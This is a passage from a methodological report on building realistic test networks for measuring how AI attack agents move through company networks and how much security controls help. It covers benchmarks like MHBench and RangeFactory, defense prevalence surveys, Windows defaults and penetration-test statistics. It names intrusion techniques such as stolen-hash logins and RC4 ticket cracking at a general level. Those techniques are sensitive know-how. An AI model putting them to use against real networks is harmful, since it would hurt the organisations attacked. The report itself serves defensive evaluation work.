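The first is MHBench, which supplied test networks for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, describe its 40 networks, which have 22 to 50 machines each and no defenders. Software generated 30 of them to resemble small companies. For each one, it creates two to four subnets of 7 to 15 machines and connects the subnets at random, with no filtering on the connections. It then selects 30% of the machines in the internal subnets as targets, draws a path from the attacker to each target, and assigns a random weakness to every hop, such as a flawed service or a file of readable passwords. A checking program confirms that every target has a working route.

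The software makes its random assignments from a list that the researchers wrote, using odds that don't come from measurements of real companies. An evaluator could replace those odds with measured prevalence, but every target would still be guaranteed to be reachable. In some real companies, an intruder on a given workstation would have no route to the target, and a baseline for those companies should include such cases.

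Singer and colleagues designed the other ten networks by hand, taking some layouts from earlier research and others from public accounts of breaches. They note that most of their environments have only one successful attack path, and they count a path as successful only if it reaches every target. Two of the hand-designed networks, each with 25 machines that all hold valuable data, show how much the layout matters. In the "star", each machine has its own flaw that lets an intruder in directly, while in the "chain", each machine holds the login for another one.

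Suppose an evaluator fully secures one machine. In the star, this protects one of the 25 sets of data. If the chain runs in single file, securing the first machine protects all 25 sets, while securing the last protects only one. Securing one machine can therefore protect between 4% and 100% of the data. Singer and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the agent obtains any one target, so by that measure securing one machine in the star would have no effect.

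Whether these networks are too hard or too easy can depend on the choice of attacker. With an ordinary command-line setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one target in 3 of the 40 networks. With the researchers' own planning software, it succeeded in 37, and in 28 of those it succeeded in all five trials. The first setup would produce a floor effect on most of the networks, and the second would produce a ceiling effect on those with several routes.

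The second project, *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), automates more of the design. It starts from public collections of known software flaws, each packaged with a program that contains it. AI agents attack each flaw separately and record the access it requires and provides. Other agents use these records to link three flaws into a chain, with one vulnerable machine in each of three network tiers. The researchers keep a network only if an agent, given working attack instructions, completes the whole chain.

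This produced 1,148 networks from 287 different chains, each in four versions with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible machines. The researchers confirmed one route through each network but did not rule out others. Almost all the weaknesses are unpatched software, the one item missing from GOAD's list, so the collection could help test how fast patching has to be. Controls on passwords, permissions or certificate templates would have little effect, because few of the weaknesses involve them.

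In one of their side experiments, software combined flaws at random, and an agent could complete the attack in only 4% of 200 proposed networks. The figure rose to 43.5% when the software matched each flaw's requirements to the access gained before it, and to 60% when it also checked the practical conditions recorded in the earlier attacks, such as the tools each one needed. Random combinations of software flaws don't represent real companies either, but the gap suggests that a few weaknesses scattered over a network often won't form a route, and that designers of test networks supply the connections themselves.

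Of the four network sizes, the largest differs from the smallest only in the surrounding machines, yet all four tested models succeeded about 10 percentage points less often on it. Kimi K3, for example, dropped from 60.8% to 50.2%. The agents also needed 51% to 74% more tool calls. A network that has the right weaknesses but is too small will therefore probably produce too high a baseline success rate. The matched design is worth copying because it lets evaluators vary one feature and keep the rest constant.

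### Decoys and working defenses

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts more between the agent and its targets. It has eight company-like ranges with 156 internal machines in total, and each range has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven subnets. Only 43 of the machines belong to an intended attack chain. The other 113 are decoys, included because most machines in a real network offer an intruder nothing immediately useful. The ranges also contain systems that older test networks tend to lack, such as internal wikis, code repositories and AI applications.

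Some ranges in AgentCyberRange run antivirus software or honeypots, fake services that reveal an intruder who interacts with them. In selected ranges, an AI defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent can lose access it has gained. These features make AgentCyberRange more like a working company's network than The Last Ones or MHBench, and they let an evaluator test what a new control adds to existing defenses.

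The six security experts who built the benchmark, each with more than five years' experience, still chose the weaknesses in its ranges. These cover 12 categories of attack technique, which is sensible for testing an agent's range of skills. In a baseline, though, this breadth gives rare weaknesses as much space as common ones, so controls against rare weaknesses look more valuable than they would be across the group the baseline represents.

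Results also varied widely between ranges. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks overall. The leading agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. If an evaluator added a control to all eight ranges, results for each range would be more informative than an average, which would mix ceiling effects with floor effects.

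Liu and colleagues also report that agents found real flaws that nobody had planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an image-generation program. This finding covers the whole benchmark, which includes separate tests on web applications. It still suggests that agents, especially those using stronger models, may find more routes than were planted.

AISI's Zero Energy, the range without a planted route, goes furthest in this direction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Leaving out the planted route therefore did not prevent a ceiling effect.

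### Collections of successful attacks

SpecterOps sells ranges like those it helped AISI build. It offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and will design custom ones. The company describes its ranges as much larger than typical test platforms, but its page gives no machine counts or lists of weaknesses. Each scenario has a known path to completion and represents attacks that worked in client networks, which the firm calls its "greatest hits".

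Each of these weaknesses existed in at least one organization, and a professional got through. An invented network can't provide that evidence. But the firm chose the cases by their outcome, so they don't show how common the weaknesses are.

Suppose a firm attacks 100 clients. Sixty have weakness A, which leads to full control in 6 cases. Ten have weakness B, which leads to full control in 9. A collection of successful attacks will contain more examples of B than of A, although A is six times as common. If the firm then picks the most instructive successes, the proportions will shift again, probably toward unusual attacks. Clients who pay to be attacked may also differ from companies that never do.

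Networks where the testers failed are also missing, along with whatever stopped them. A designer working only from successes may therefore leave out the most effective defenses. The baseline would then be too easy to attack, and the evaluator might credit a new control with protection that many real companies already get from something else.

The same selection affects other networks here. One of MHBench's hand-designed networks is a faithful model of the network breached in 2017 at the credit bureau Equifax. It has 48 databases behind two web servers, and one of those servers holds the logins for every database. Singer and colleagues still had to assume that the stolen file contained only database logins, since public reports don't list what else was in it. Any other logins might have opened further routes. RangeFactory selects by outcome more directly. It discarded 692 of 1,840 candidate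 networks because its agent did not complete the attack.

### Why designers plant routes

A guaranteed route makes failures easier to interpret when measuring capability. If an agent fails on a network that may have no route, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was too weak or the task was impossible. Jiang and colleagues tested 200 carefully assembled candidate networks. Of these, 190 passed checks that their machines and services were running, but the researchers' agent completed the attack in only 120. Without that last test, the benchmark would have included 70 networks with no confirmed route, and agents would have lost marks for failing on them.

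A known route also allows partial credit. Ghanem says that a simple puzzle shows only whether the agent solved it, whereas preset checkpoints show how far it got. This matters to AISI because it often has only a short time to test a model before release. In April, when only Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, completion rates could not have separated the other models, but step counts could. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that step counts later showed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, keeping pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalling.

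Ghanem also defends building ranges by hand. Software that assembles a network from a list of weaknesses tends to lose the connections that make an intrusion coherent, such as a document in one department that describes another's systems. He is equally critical of ranges made for training people, which often contain one weakness and little to distract from it. AISI's ranges begin after the initial break-in because there are many ways to break in, and the institute wants to measure what follows.

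These are good reasons, and they also apply to evaluating controls. If the agent fails on the baseline network, running it on a range with a confirmed route can help show whether it lacks the necessary skills.

### The same features in a comparison

Using success on a network with a guaranteed attack route as the baseline for a control creates a problem. If the designers included the weakness that the control closes, that weakness is always present. The test can then measure the control's effect on that particular layout, but evaluators need another source to estimate how common the weakness is in real networks.

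Partial credit causes a less obvious problem, which can be calculated from RangeFactory's results. When given a description of each network's flaws, Kimi K3 reached the first target in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%, and its average progress along the chain was 64.6%. Suppose a patch removes one of the three flaws, the agent has no other route, and it performs as before up to that point.

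| Flaw removed | Fall in complete attacks | Average progress left | Fall in average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.7 points | 0% | 64.6 points |
| Second | 55.7 points | 24.6% | 40.0 points |
| Third | 55.7 points | 46.0% | 18.6 points |

All three patches protect the final target equally well. By average progress, the first looks more than three times as valuable as the third, only because the flaw it removes comes earlier. An early block can be better because it also protects the machines in between, but an evaluator who wants to count that benefit should say what those machines are worth, which a step count doesn't measure. On The Last Ones, a control that acts at step 25 would barely change the average progress of a model that usually stalls at step 11.

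*Hackers or Hallucinators?* concludes that current multi-machine test networks are too small, simple and static to support general claims about attacks on large companies. For testing security controls, the size of a network may be easier to fix than its designers' choice of weaknesses, because an evaluator can add machines but needs data on real organizations to replace the weaknesses.

The table compares the six sets of networks as their designers supply them.

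| Network | Size and layout | Weaknesses | Routes to the goal | Defenses | Who chose the weaknesses | Use as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 machines, 4 subnets | A 32-step planted chain, from web flaws to stolen logins | One intended | None active | AISI, with SpecterOps | Poor for single controls; could test monitoring if a defender is added |
| GOAD | 5 Windows servers, 3 domains, 2 forests, one segment | Ten kinds, mostly misconfigurations | Probably several; no published count | None described | The lab's creators at Orange Cyberdefense | Good raw material for Active Directory tests after editing |
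| MHBench | 40 networks, 22–50 machines each | Software flaws and readable passwords | Mostly one; many in the star layouts | None | Researchers, using random assignment, earlier studies and breach reports | Useful generator if measured prevalence replaces the built-in odds |
| AgentCyberRange | 8 ranges, 15–23 machines each, 3–7 subnets | Chosen to cover 12 categories of technique | Intended chains of 3–6 machines; others possible | Antivirus, honeypots or an AI defender in some ranges | Six security experts | Suits tests of what a control adds to existing defenses, reported by range |
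| RangeFactory | 1,148 networks, about 7–50 visible machines, 3 tiers | Three known software flaws per network | One confirmed; others not ruled out | None described | AI agents, from public collections of flaws | Limited mainly to patching and the effect of network size |
| SpecterOps's ranges | No machine counts published | Attacks that worked on clients | Known completion paths | Not specified | SpecterOps, from its "greatest hits" | Realistic individual attacks, but no guide to prevalence |

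## Deciding which organization the baseline represents and which defenses stay on

To replace planted weaknesses with measured ones, an evaluator has to choose which group of organizations to take the measurements from, then decide which of that group's ordinary defenses stay on while the AI attacks.

### Choosing the group

Size is the feature with the best data. The UK government surveys businesses about their security every year, most recently in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Among large businesses (at least 250 employees), 90% require two-factor login, meaning a password plus a second proof such as a code from a phone, compared with 43% of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees).

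The figure for all businesses is 47%, close to the micro figure because most British businesses are micro businesses. A network built from UK-wide averages therefore represents a firm with a handful of employees. An evaluator who cares about break-ins at large companies needs a separate network for them.

An architecture practice with 30 employees probably has no security specialist. In small businesses, the person in charge of security is most often an office manager, and 64% of these firms pay an outside provider. If the provider set up every workstation from one template, the workstations may all share a local administrator password. The office network is probably flat because there is little to divide. But the practice may have few service accounts and no certificate server. If its staff log in only through cloud accounts, it may not have Active Directory, in which case a test network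 built around a Windows domain would not represent it.

A manufacturer with 5,000 employees and six plants has different problems. It may have bought competitors and connected their domains to its own, adding decades of surplus permissions. Some equipment may need old Windows versions that the company can't replace without stopping a production line. It probably has hundreds of service accounts and its own certificate server. But it also has more protection. 85% of large businesses have separate Wi-Fi networks for staff and visitors, compared with 38% of all businesses, so most large businesses divide their networks at least somewhere.

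Apart from the percentages, these profiles are plausible guesses that an evaluator would need to check. They still show why the group matters, since repairing certificate templates could help the manufacturer but do nothing for the architects. Giving every workstation its own administrator password might help both.

Sector also matters, partly because penetration testers find different weaknesses in different industries. Companies also follow different rules and schemes in different countries. In the UK, 35% of large businesses hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, up from 21% a year earlier. The British percentages may not apply to a baseline that represents German or American companies.

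A network's age matters because old settings stay in place. A domain created in 2003 may still have permissions and exceptions that nobody remembers adding, whereas a company founded in 2024 started with recent software.

The last feature is where the company manages its logins. Many companies connect Active Directory to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service. Patton and Metcalf describe three connections that could let an intruder cross between them: the server that synchronizes accounts, the agent that checks cloud logins against the local directory, and the computer account that supports single sign-on. A baseline network without Entra ID has none of these connections, so it can't be used to test controls that protect them. Patton and Metcalf don't estimate how often companies leave these connections exposed.

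It also helps to choose a group whose security somebody has measured. Only 13% of UK businesses had a penetration test in the year before DSIT's survey, so test reports describe a small minority. An evaluator whose baseline represents micro businesses would find good data on their basic defenses but probably very little on weaknesses inside their networks.

### How common the ordinary defenses are

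The table gives DSIT's figures for the defenses that matter most in a lateral movement test.

| Defense | All UK businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% | 93% |
| Firewalls covering the network and individual devices | 74% | 93% |
| Administrator rights limited to specific users | 73% | 96% |
| Security controls on company devices | 61% | 91% |
| Two-factor login for any network or application | 47% | 90% |
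| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | Higher; no figure given |
| Tools for security monitoring | 32% | Higher; no figure given |

These defenses tend to occur together. DSIT reports that 24% of businesses have controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, which Computer Weekly lists as firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. The closest matches in the table are the first four rows and the 14-day update policy. If businesses adopted those five independently, about 9% would have them all. A network with a random selection of defenses would therefore resemble few real businesses. Two networks, one with most of the defenses and one with few, would represent the group better.

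The percentages are probably less reliable than they look. Businesses reported on themselves, and even the person most responsible for security doesn't always know the details. For example, 22% of businesses couldn't say whether they had cyber insurance. The figures for large businesses come from only 155 firms, so a result of 90% has a margin of error of about five points. The percentages also count organizations rather than machines. A company with malware protection on 95% of its computers gives the same answer as one with complete coverage, even though an intruder may find one of the unprotected computers.

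### Five defenses, for and against

Keeping antivirus on is the easiest choice, because a baseline without it represents fewer than one in five UK businesses and about one in 14 large ones. The main argument for leaving it out is that it makes tests harder to repeat, since vendors update their products constantly and an agent tested in June may face different software from one tested in March. Freezing the antivirus version for the length of the experiment mostly solves this problem.

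A host firewall filters the traffic that reaches a single machine. It should usually stay on, with openings for the file sharing and remote administration that staff need. Without those openings, it would block much of the lateral movement but also much of the company's work. If the evaluator switches the firewall off, the agent can reach services that it couldn't reach at most companies, which may give it routes that few real intruders have.

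It is harder to decide whether to include endpoint detection, which monitors each machine for suspicious behavior and then blocks it or alerts someone. DSIT's published list of controls doesn't include it. The closest item is security monitoring tools, at 32%, but that could include products that monitor only network traffic. Leaving endpoint detection out is reasonable for the architects. The manufacturer probably has it, though perhaps not on every machine.

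The evaluator must also decide what happens after an alert. DSIT found that 76% of large businesses but only 21% of micro businesses had formal plans for handling incidents. If nobody in the test responds to alerts, as in AISI's Zero Energy range, the only benefit of endpoint detection is what it blocks automatically, so the results would understate its value to a company whose staff investigate alerts.

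In a realistic baseline, most machines are a few weeks or months behind on updates, and perhaps one or two have been forgotten for years. This is more typical than a fully updated network, which has no old software flaws for the agent to use, or one with no updates since installation, which may have hundreds. The 34% figure doesn't show how far behind machines are, because it measures policies. A firm without a 14-day policy may still receive updates automatically, and a firm with one may miss some machines.

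How much two-factor login hinders an agent depends on where the company uses it. The survey question covers any network or application, so a company that protects only its email counts as having it. An agent that starts on an employee's workstation may never encounter the second factor. The evaluator should put it on email, cloud accounts and remote access if the group uses it there. The survey doesn't show how many companies have the stronger control of requiring it for every administrator login inside the network.

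Almost all large businesses report restricting administrator rights, yet NSA and CISA list excessive permissions among the common problems they find in large organizations. Both can be true if most employees have ordinary accounts and a few have far more access than they need, so the baseline should include both kinds of account.

### The case for a bare network

Some evaluators would rather remove all of these defenses. Running fewer products leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in the agent's success rate. A bare network is also cheaper to build and easier for other researchers to copy, and it avoids the floor effect that arises when the defenses already stop a weak agent in every run.

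But removing the defenses can change the control's measured effect. Suppose a network has two independent routes to the target, each of which works 60% of the time, and the control closes the first. On the bare network, the control lowers the attack's success rate from 84% to 60%, a drop of 24 points. Now suppose an antivirus product cuts one route's success rate to 10%.

| Network | Success without the control | Success with the control | Fall |
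|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| Antivirus weakens the second route | 64% | 10% | 54 points |
| Antivirus weakens the first route | 64% | 60% | 4 points |

If the antivirus weakens the route that the control leaves open, the control helps more than twice as much as it does on the bare network, but if the antivirus weakens the route that the control closes, the control adds almost nothing. An evaluator who tested only the bare network couldn't tell which result a company with antivirus should expect.

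The bare network is better for testing whether a control works at all. For example, to learn whether required signatures stop an intruder from using unsigned traffic, an evaluator needs a network with that one route and as little else as possible. The bare network also suits comparisons between two versions of the same control, if the other defenses would affect both versions equally.

A bare network can also give a reliable estimate of a control's relative effect in a narrow case, where the attacker has only one route and the control cuts that route's chance of success by the same proportion, such as half, whatever other defenses are on. The fall in percentage points still depends on the success rate without the control.

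An evaluator can check whether a bare network is an adequate substitute for a defended one by testing both with and without the security control. If the control's effect is about the same in both networks, the bare one will probably do for further tests of that control with the same agent. If the effects differ, the results from the defended network are the ones to use for advice to companies.

### A rule for background defenses

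A workable rule is to keep a defense on if at least two thirds of the group have it and leave it out if fewer than one third do. If the share is in between, the evaluator should test the network with and without it. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the evaluator should fix them before the first run so that the results can't influence them.

The control being tested is always off in the baseline, even if nearly every organization has it. How common the control is affects how much wider adoption would help the group as a whole. If 90% of the group already have it, wider adoption can help only the remaining 10%.

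For large UK businesses, the rule leaves on every defense that has a figure in the survey table. Rapid patching and monitoring tools have no figures, so the evaluator should test the baseline with and without them. For UK businesses as a whole, malware protection, firewalls and limited administrator rights stay on. Monitoring tools are just below the threshold, so they are left out. Device controls, two-factor login and rapid patching fall in between.

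Three in-between defenses, each either on or off, give eight possible combinations. Because defenses tend to occur together, an evaluator with a limited budget can start with two networks, one with all three defenses and one with none.

The evaluator then weights the results by how common each version is. If a control lowers success by 10 points in networks with two-factor login and 30 points in those without it, the average for UK businesses is 0.47 × 10 + 0.53 × 30, or 20.6 points. If the two networks differ in several defenses, the weights are less certain because the survey gives no figure for businesses with none of the three. In that case, reporting each result beside the average is better.

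### What current Windows versions turn on

Keeping the vendor's defaults doesn't avoid these decisions, because Microsoft changes its defaults often, and some of the changes reach machines that companies installed years ago.

Whether Windows requires signed file-sharing traffic by default depends on the edition and the direction of the connection. According to Microsoft, the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11 version 24H2, released in October 2024, require signing on both outgoing and incoming connections. The Home edition doesn't require it on either. Windows Server 2025, released a month later, requires signing only on outgoing connections, so it can still accept unsigned traffic from an older machine. Microsoft's broader statement that both new systems require signing therefore overstates the server's default protection.

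The two systems also slow password guessing by waiting two seconds, by default, after each failed login to a file share. Microsoft calculates that an attack of 90,000 guesses would now take 50 hours instead of five minutes. An AI agent limited to a few hours might guess a weak password on an older server but not on a new one.

Directory signing applies the same kind of protection to the traffic that programs use to query Active Directory. According to Microsoft, new Active Directory deployments on Windows Server 2025 require it, but it is optional on Windows Server 2019 and earlier. Installing updates doesn't change this default. When Microsoft released its March 2020 updates, it wrote that neither they nor later updates in the foreseeable future would do so.

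Credential Guard protects stored logins even from malicious software with administrator rights. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* lists it as on by default starting with Windows 11 version 22H2, released in September 2022, and Windows Server 2025, on devices that meet its requirements. Virtual machines in a test range may not meet those requirements, so an "unchanged" installation could lack a protection that the same version has on an office laptop.

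Microsoft is also retiring NTLM, a family of older Windows login protocols. The newer system, Kerberos, uses encrypted tickets. Microsoft removed NTLMv1, the oldest NTLM version still in use, from Windows 11 24H2 and Server 2025, but some Wi-Fi and VPN connections still relied on its cryptography. Since October 13, 2026, updates have blocked that remaining use by default on machines where Credential Guard is off and nobody has chosen a setting. Microsoft notes that the update doesn't write a new value, so the setting is blank both before and after, and an evaluator who recorded only the settings would miss the change.

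Microsoft's *NTLM signing security improvements in Windows* (2026) describes another change, which began on November 10. Windows clients now offer signatures on all NTLM connections except anonymous ones, according to *Windows NTLM安全机制调整* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Servers still accept clients that don't sign, but Microsoft plans to make servers refuse them by default from May 2027.

The retirement of RC4, an old encryption method, also affects older servers. An intruder who obtains a ticket encrypted with RC4 may be able to work out a service account's password. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) covers every Windows Server version from 2012 to 2025. Updates in January 2026 introduced warnings, and those from April 14 made the stronger AES encryption the default for accounts with no explicit setting. Microsoft removed the option to return to warnings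 alone in July, according to its *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections* (2026).

Exceptions that administrators set explicitly still apply. Some companies need them for older non-Windows devices, and Microsoft warns that exempting the whole domain exposes all of its accounts. A fully updated network can therefore still have the weakness, but only where an administrator has allowed it.

The next server version will change the defaults much more. *Windows Server 2028 Preview* (Hartig, 2026) describes the public preview that Microsoft released on November 17. New installations of Server Core, the edition without a graphical desktop, have hundreds of security settings on by default, including required signing and encryption of file-sharing traffic. Microsoft also plans to disable NTLM by default in most cases in the next server version, according to *Advancing Windows security* (mariamgewida,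 2026).

Ordinary companies may take years to reach that state. Laurente-Ticong (2026) warns in *Windows Server 2028* that the stricter controls could disrupt older business applications, and companies that depend on them may postpone the upgrade or relax the settings. An evaluator who builds a network from preview software today would test defaults that hardly any company uses yet.

### What an upgrade leaves unchanged

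An in-place upgrade installs a new Windows version over the old one and keeps the programs and many of the settings. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows Server 2025*, companies can upgrade directly from Windows Server 2012 R2 to Server 2025. A server running the 2025 version may therefore still have some settings from 2013.

Directory signing is the clearest case, because an upgraded server keeps its existing setting. Credential Guard, by contrast, is on after an upgrade to Windows 11 22H2 or Server 2025 unless someone explicitly disabled it, according to Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard*.

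Even two protections introduced in the same Windows version can differ in whether an upgrade turns them on. On a Microsoft event page by Poulsen, a Microsoft employee said in October 2022 that upgrading to Windows 11 22H2 would turn on Credential Guard, but only a clean installation would turn on LSA protection, which guards the Windows process that handles logins.

The table compares three servers an evaluator might use in a baseline. It assumes all three have the July 2026 updates and, except where noted, default settings.

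| Protection | New Server 2025 installation | Server 2025 after an in-place upgrade | Server 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory signing, on a domain controller | Required | Keeps the earlier setting | Optional |
| Credential Guard | On if the machine qualifies | On if the machine qualifies, unless someone had disabled it | Off |
| NTLMv1 | Removed | Removed | Still present |
| RC4 for service tickets | Off by default | Off by default; explicit exceptions stay | Off by default; explicit exceptions stay |

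A new installation can be safer than a typical network. TrustedSec's *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing* reports that most Active Directory environments its consultants assess still don't require directory signing, even though Server 2025 does by default. TrustedSec gives no percentage, and its clients may not represent all companies. An evaluator who tests whether requiring directory signing helps on a new Server 2025 domain would see no change, because the domain already requires it, and could wrongly conclude that companies don't need it.

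A test network built from an old installation can be weaker than a typical one. If an evaluator installs Windows Server 2019 from its original disc and adds no updates, the server still allows RC4 by default and has every flaw that Microsoft has since fixed. Turning off RC4 might then greatly reduce the agent's success. A company running the same version with current updates would already have RC4 turned off, unless an administrator had made an exception.

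A test network can be too weak in some ways and too strong in others. A newly created domain on old, unpatched software has more technical flaws than most company networks but fewer of the weaknesses that build up over time. These errors are unlikely to cancel out because they affect different controls.

### Choosing a mix of versions

The versions should match both what the group runs and how its machines got there. In practice, this means four steps:

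1. Take the share of each Windows version from an inventory of the group, counting workstations, ordinary servers and domain controllers separately. One old domain controller may matter more than 50 old workstations.

2. Reproduce the installation history. If most of the group's servers are upgrades, install the earlier version, configure it, and then upgrade it. A new installation of the same final version may have different settings.

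3. Choose a date for the network and apply the group's usual patching delay. On December 1, 2026, a company that installs updates within 14 days would have the November change to NTLM signing. A company three months behind would have the July change to RC4 but neither the October nor the November change to NTLM.

4. Check how the finished machines behave, then correct any setting for which measured prevalence is available. Measurements of real networks take priority over vendor defaults.

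For the manufacturer, these steps might produce a domain with one new Server 2025 controller and two older ones running Server 2019. TrustedSec describes the new default as applying to each Server 2025 controller, so the older two could still accept unsigned directory traffic, and an agent would need to find only one of them. The architects' network might have a single upgraded server and a few Windows 11 Pro laptops of about the same age.

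Good inventories are often unavailable. Without one, the evaluator can build two networks, one from new installations with current updates and one from older versions with a realistic update delay, and test the control on both. If the effect is similar, the exact mix of old and new systems probably matters little for that control. If the effect is large on one network and close to zero on the other, the evaluator should report both results rather than a single average, which would depend almost entirely on a guess about how many companies resemble each network.

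The mix also needs a review date. Once Windows servers begin refusing unsigned NTLM connections in 2027, a baseline built in late 2026 will no longer represent companies that install updates promptly. It may still represent companies that don't, so the evaluator can keep the old network for comparison and build a second one with the updates installed.

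## What penetration-test statistics show about common weaknesses

In a penetration test, specialists or software attack a network with its owner's permission and report what worked. This can reveal weaknesses that the organization doesn't know about and so couldn't report in a survey of its defenses. Several testing companies and one US agency publish their results. To use one of their percentages, an evaluator needs to know which organizations they tested, what they counted as a finding, and what the denominator is.

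Suppose testers examine 100 networks that all have the same weakness, and 100 of their 800 findings concern it. Its prevalence is 100%, but its finding share, meaning its share of all recorded findings, is 12.5%. If the organizations then fix half of their other problems, the total falls to 450 findings and the finding share rises to 22%, although the weakness is as common as before.

Adding up the published percentages often shows whether they are shares of findings or prevalences. Shares of findings add up to 100%, but prevalences can add up to much more because one network can have many weaknesses.

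### CISA's success rates

CISA assesses organizations at their request. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes an assessment as a two-week penetration test, with one week spent on the internal network. According to CISA's analysis of its fiscal 2023 results, the agency tested federal civilian bodies, operators of important infrastructure, and some state, local and tribal organizations that year. The US Coast Guard tested maritime organizations.

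CISA's infographic *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* lists the techniques that worked at each stage of an attack, each with a percentage described as its success rate across 145 assessments. One lateral movement technique, logging in with a stolen password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password), is listed at 26.55%, which seems to mean that it worked in about a quarter of assessments.

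But the nine lateral movement figures, including one for "other", are almost certainly shares of 290 recorded successes rather than success rates across the 145 assessments. Stolen hashes account for 77 of those successes. The figures add up to 99.9%, which success rates would have no reason to do, since testers can use several techniques in one assessment. The smallest figure, 0.34%, would be half an assessment out of 145, but all nine fit whole numbers out of 290.

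These 77 successes came from at most 77 assessments, so the technique worked in at most 53% of all assessments. The figure could be lower if CISA counted some assessments more than once. The table applies the same calculation to other techniques and to CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, which covers 112 assessments. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Technique | Fiscal year | Published figure | Successes that fit it | Highest possible share of assessments |
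|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in with a valid account | 2021 | 51.5% | 70 of 136 | 63% |
| Getting in with a valid account | 2023 | 41.3% | 135 of 327 | 93% |
| Answering name lookups falsely | 2021 | 19.9% | 61 of 306 | 54% |
| Answering name lookups falsely | 2023 | 12.6% | 87 of 693 | 60% |
| Moving with a stolen password hash | 2021 | 27.3% | 53 of 194 | 47% |
| Moving with a stolen password hash | 2023 | 26.6% | 77 of 290 | 53% |

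The published figure for name lookups fell by more than a third between the two editions, even though the highest possible share of assessments with this weakness rose from 54% to 60%. The figure fell because testers recorded many more successes of other kinds at the same stage of the attack. An evaluator who read 12.6% as prevalence would include the weakness in one test network in eight, when including it in more than half might be right.

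The highest possible shares may be close to the real ones. In the 2023 infographic, no technique at any stage has more than 135 successes, which is consistent with CISA counting each technique at most once per assessment but doesn't prove it. The total of 693 is less certain than the others because the published percentages for that stage add up to about 102%.

CISA's descriptions of the figures vary. Its analysis gives valid accounts as 41% of successful attempts, which is a share of findings, but describes false answers to name lookups as succeeding in "13% of assessments". CISA also reports 143 assessments in the analysis and in the alert announcing the results, but 145 in the infographic. Using 143 instead of 145 would raise the shares in the table by little more than a percentage point.

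Even a correct prevalence figure would measure how common a technique is, not the weakness that made it possible. A tester might obtain a valid account because someone kept a default password, fell for a phishing email, or forgot to remove a former employee's account. Each cause would require a different change to the baseline network.

The Coast Guard's results are easier to use because they give the share of organizations affected. It found default passwords at 94.4% of the organizations it assessed, and its testers cracked passwords to reach domain administrator accounts in 89% of assessments. The analysis doesn't give the number of Coast Guard assessments, but the smallest number that fits both percentages is 18, so the results may come from a small group of maritime organizations.

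CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* warns that the sample is too small to be a "rigorous statistical representation" of US organizations. The 2023 edition, published in September 2024, appears to be the latest.

### Severe findings at CyberCX

More recent data from CyberCX (2026), a security company in Australia and New Zealand, show that 29% of its 2025 assessments had at least one severe finding, down from 33% in 2023. The company drew on 70,000 findings from more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers in three years.

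CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026) confirms that the 29% is a share of assessments, but these include very different kinds of test. Many examine a website or the systems that a company exposes to the internet, and never reach the internal network. The evaluator needs the figures for internal tests to set a lateral movement baseline.

Those figures appear in an online summary of the full report, *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (Vedeneev et al., 2026), but not in CyberCX's announcement.

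| CyberCX service | Tests with a severe finding |
|---|---|
| Active Directory assessment | 78% |
| Internal network penetration test | 71% |
| Network segmentation review | 47% |
| External network penetration test | 26% |
| Web application penetration test | 26% |
| Internal network vulnerability assessment | 18% |

The 71% is probably a three-year figure, because the same summary gives yearly rates for internal penetration tests of 74.0% in 2023, 72.4% in 2024 and 66.4% in 2025, which average 70.9%. An evaluator building a current baseline should therefore start from the 2025 rate of 66.4%. The 78% for Active Directory probably covers three years too, but the summary gives no yearly rates for it.

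The summary also needs checking against the original report. It gives a rate of 34% for communications, media and technology companies, which is above the average for all industries, but CyberCX's announcement lists them among the sectors with the lowest rates.

The type of test seems to matter more than the sector. In the summary, sector figures range from 22% in financial services to 37.5% in manufacturing and construction, while figures for internal network tests alone range from 18% to 71%. A vulnerability assessment usually lists possible problems without exploiting them, whereas a penetration tester can combine several small problems into a serious one. This may explain much of the gap, although the two services may also have different clients.

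These rates don't show how common any particular weakness is. A severe finding is any problem that CyberCX rates critical or high, so two networks could both count toward the 71% without sharing a weakness. The summary lists the three most common severe findings in internal tests in 2025: unencrypted sensitive data, insecure name lookups and faulty certificate services. This supports including the last two in a baseline, but it doesn't show how often they should appear.

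BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a very different figure for internal networks, a critical finding rate of 0.04%. The report covers 4,970 tests of all kinds and 531,770 findings. The rate is a share of findings, so if 100 internal tests produced 1,000 findings each, 40 would be critical, enough to affect 40 of the 100 networks. BreachLock warns that large internal tests produce very high counts, mostly from encryption and file-sharing problems. Its rate also excludes high-severity findings, which CyberCX includes.

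### Automated tests of internal networks

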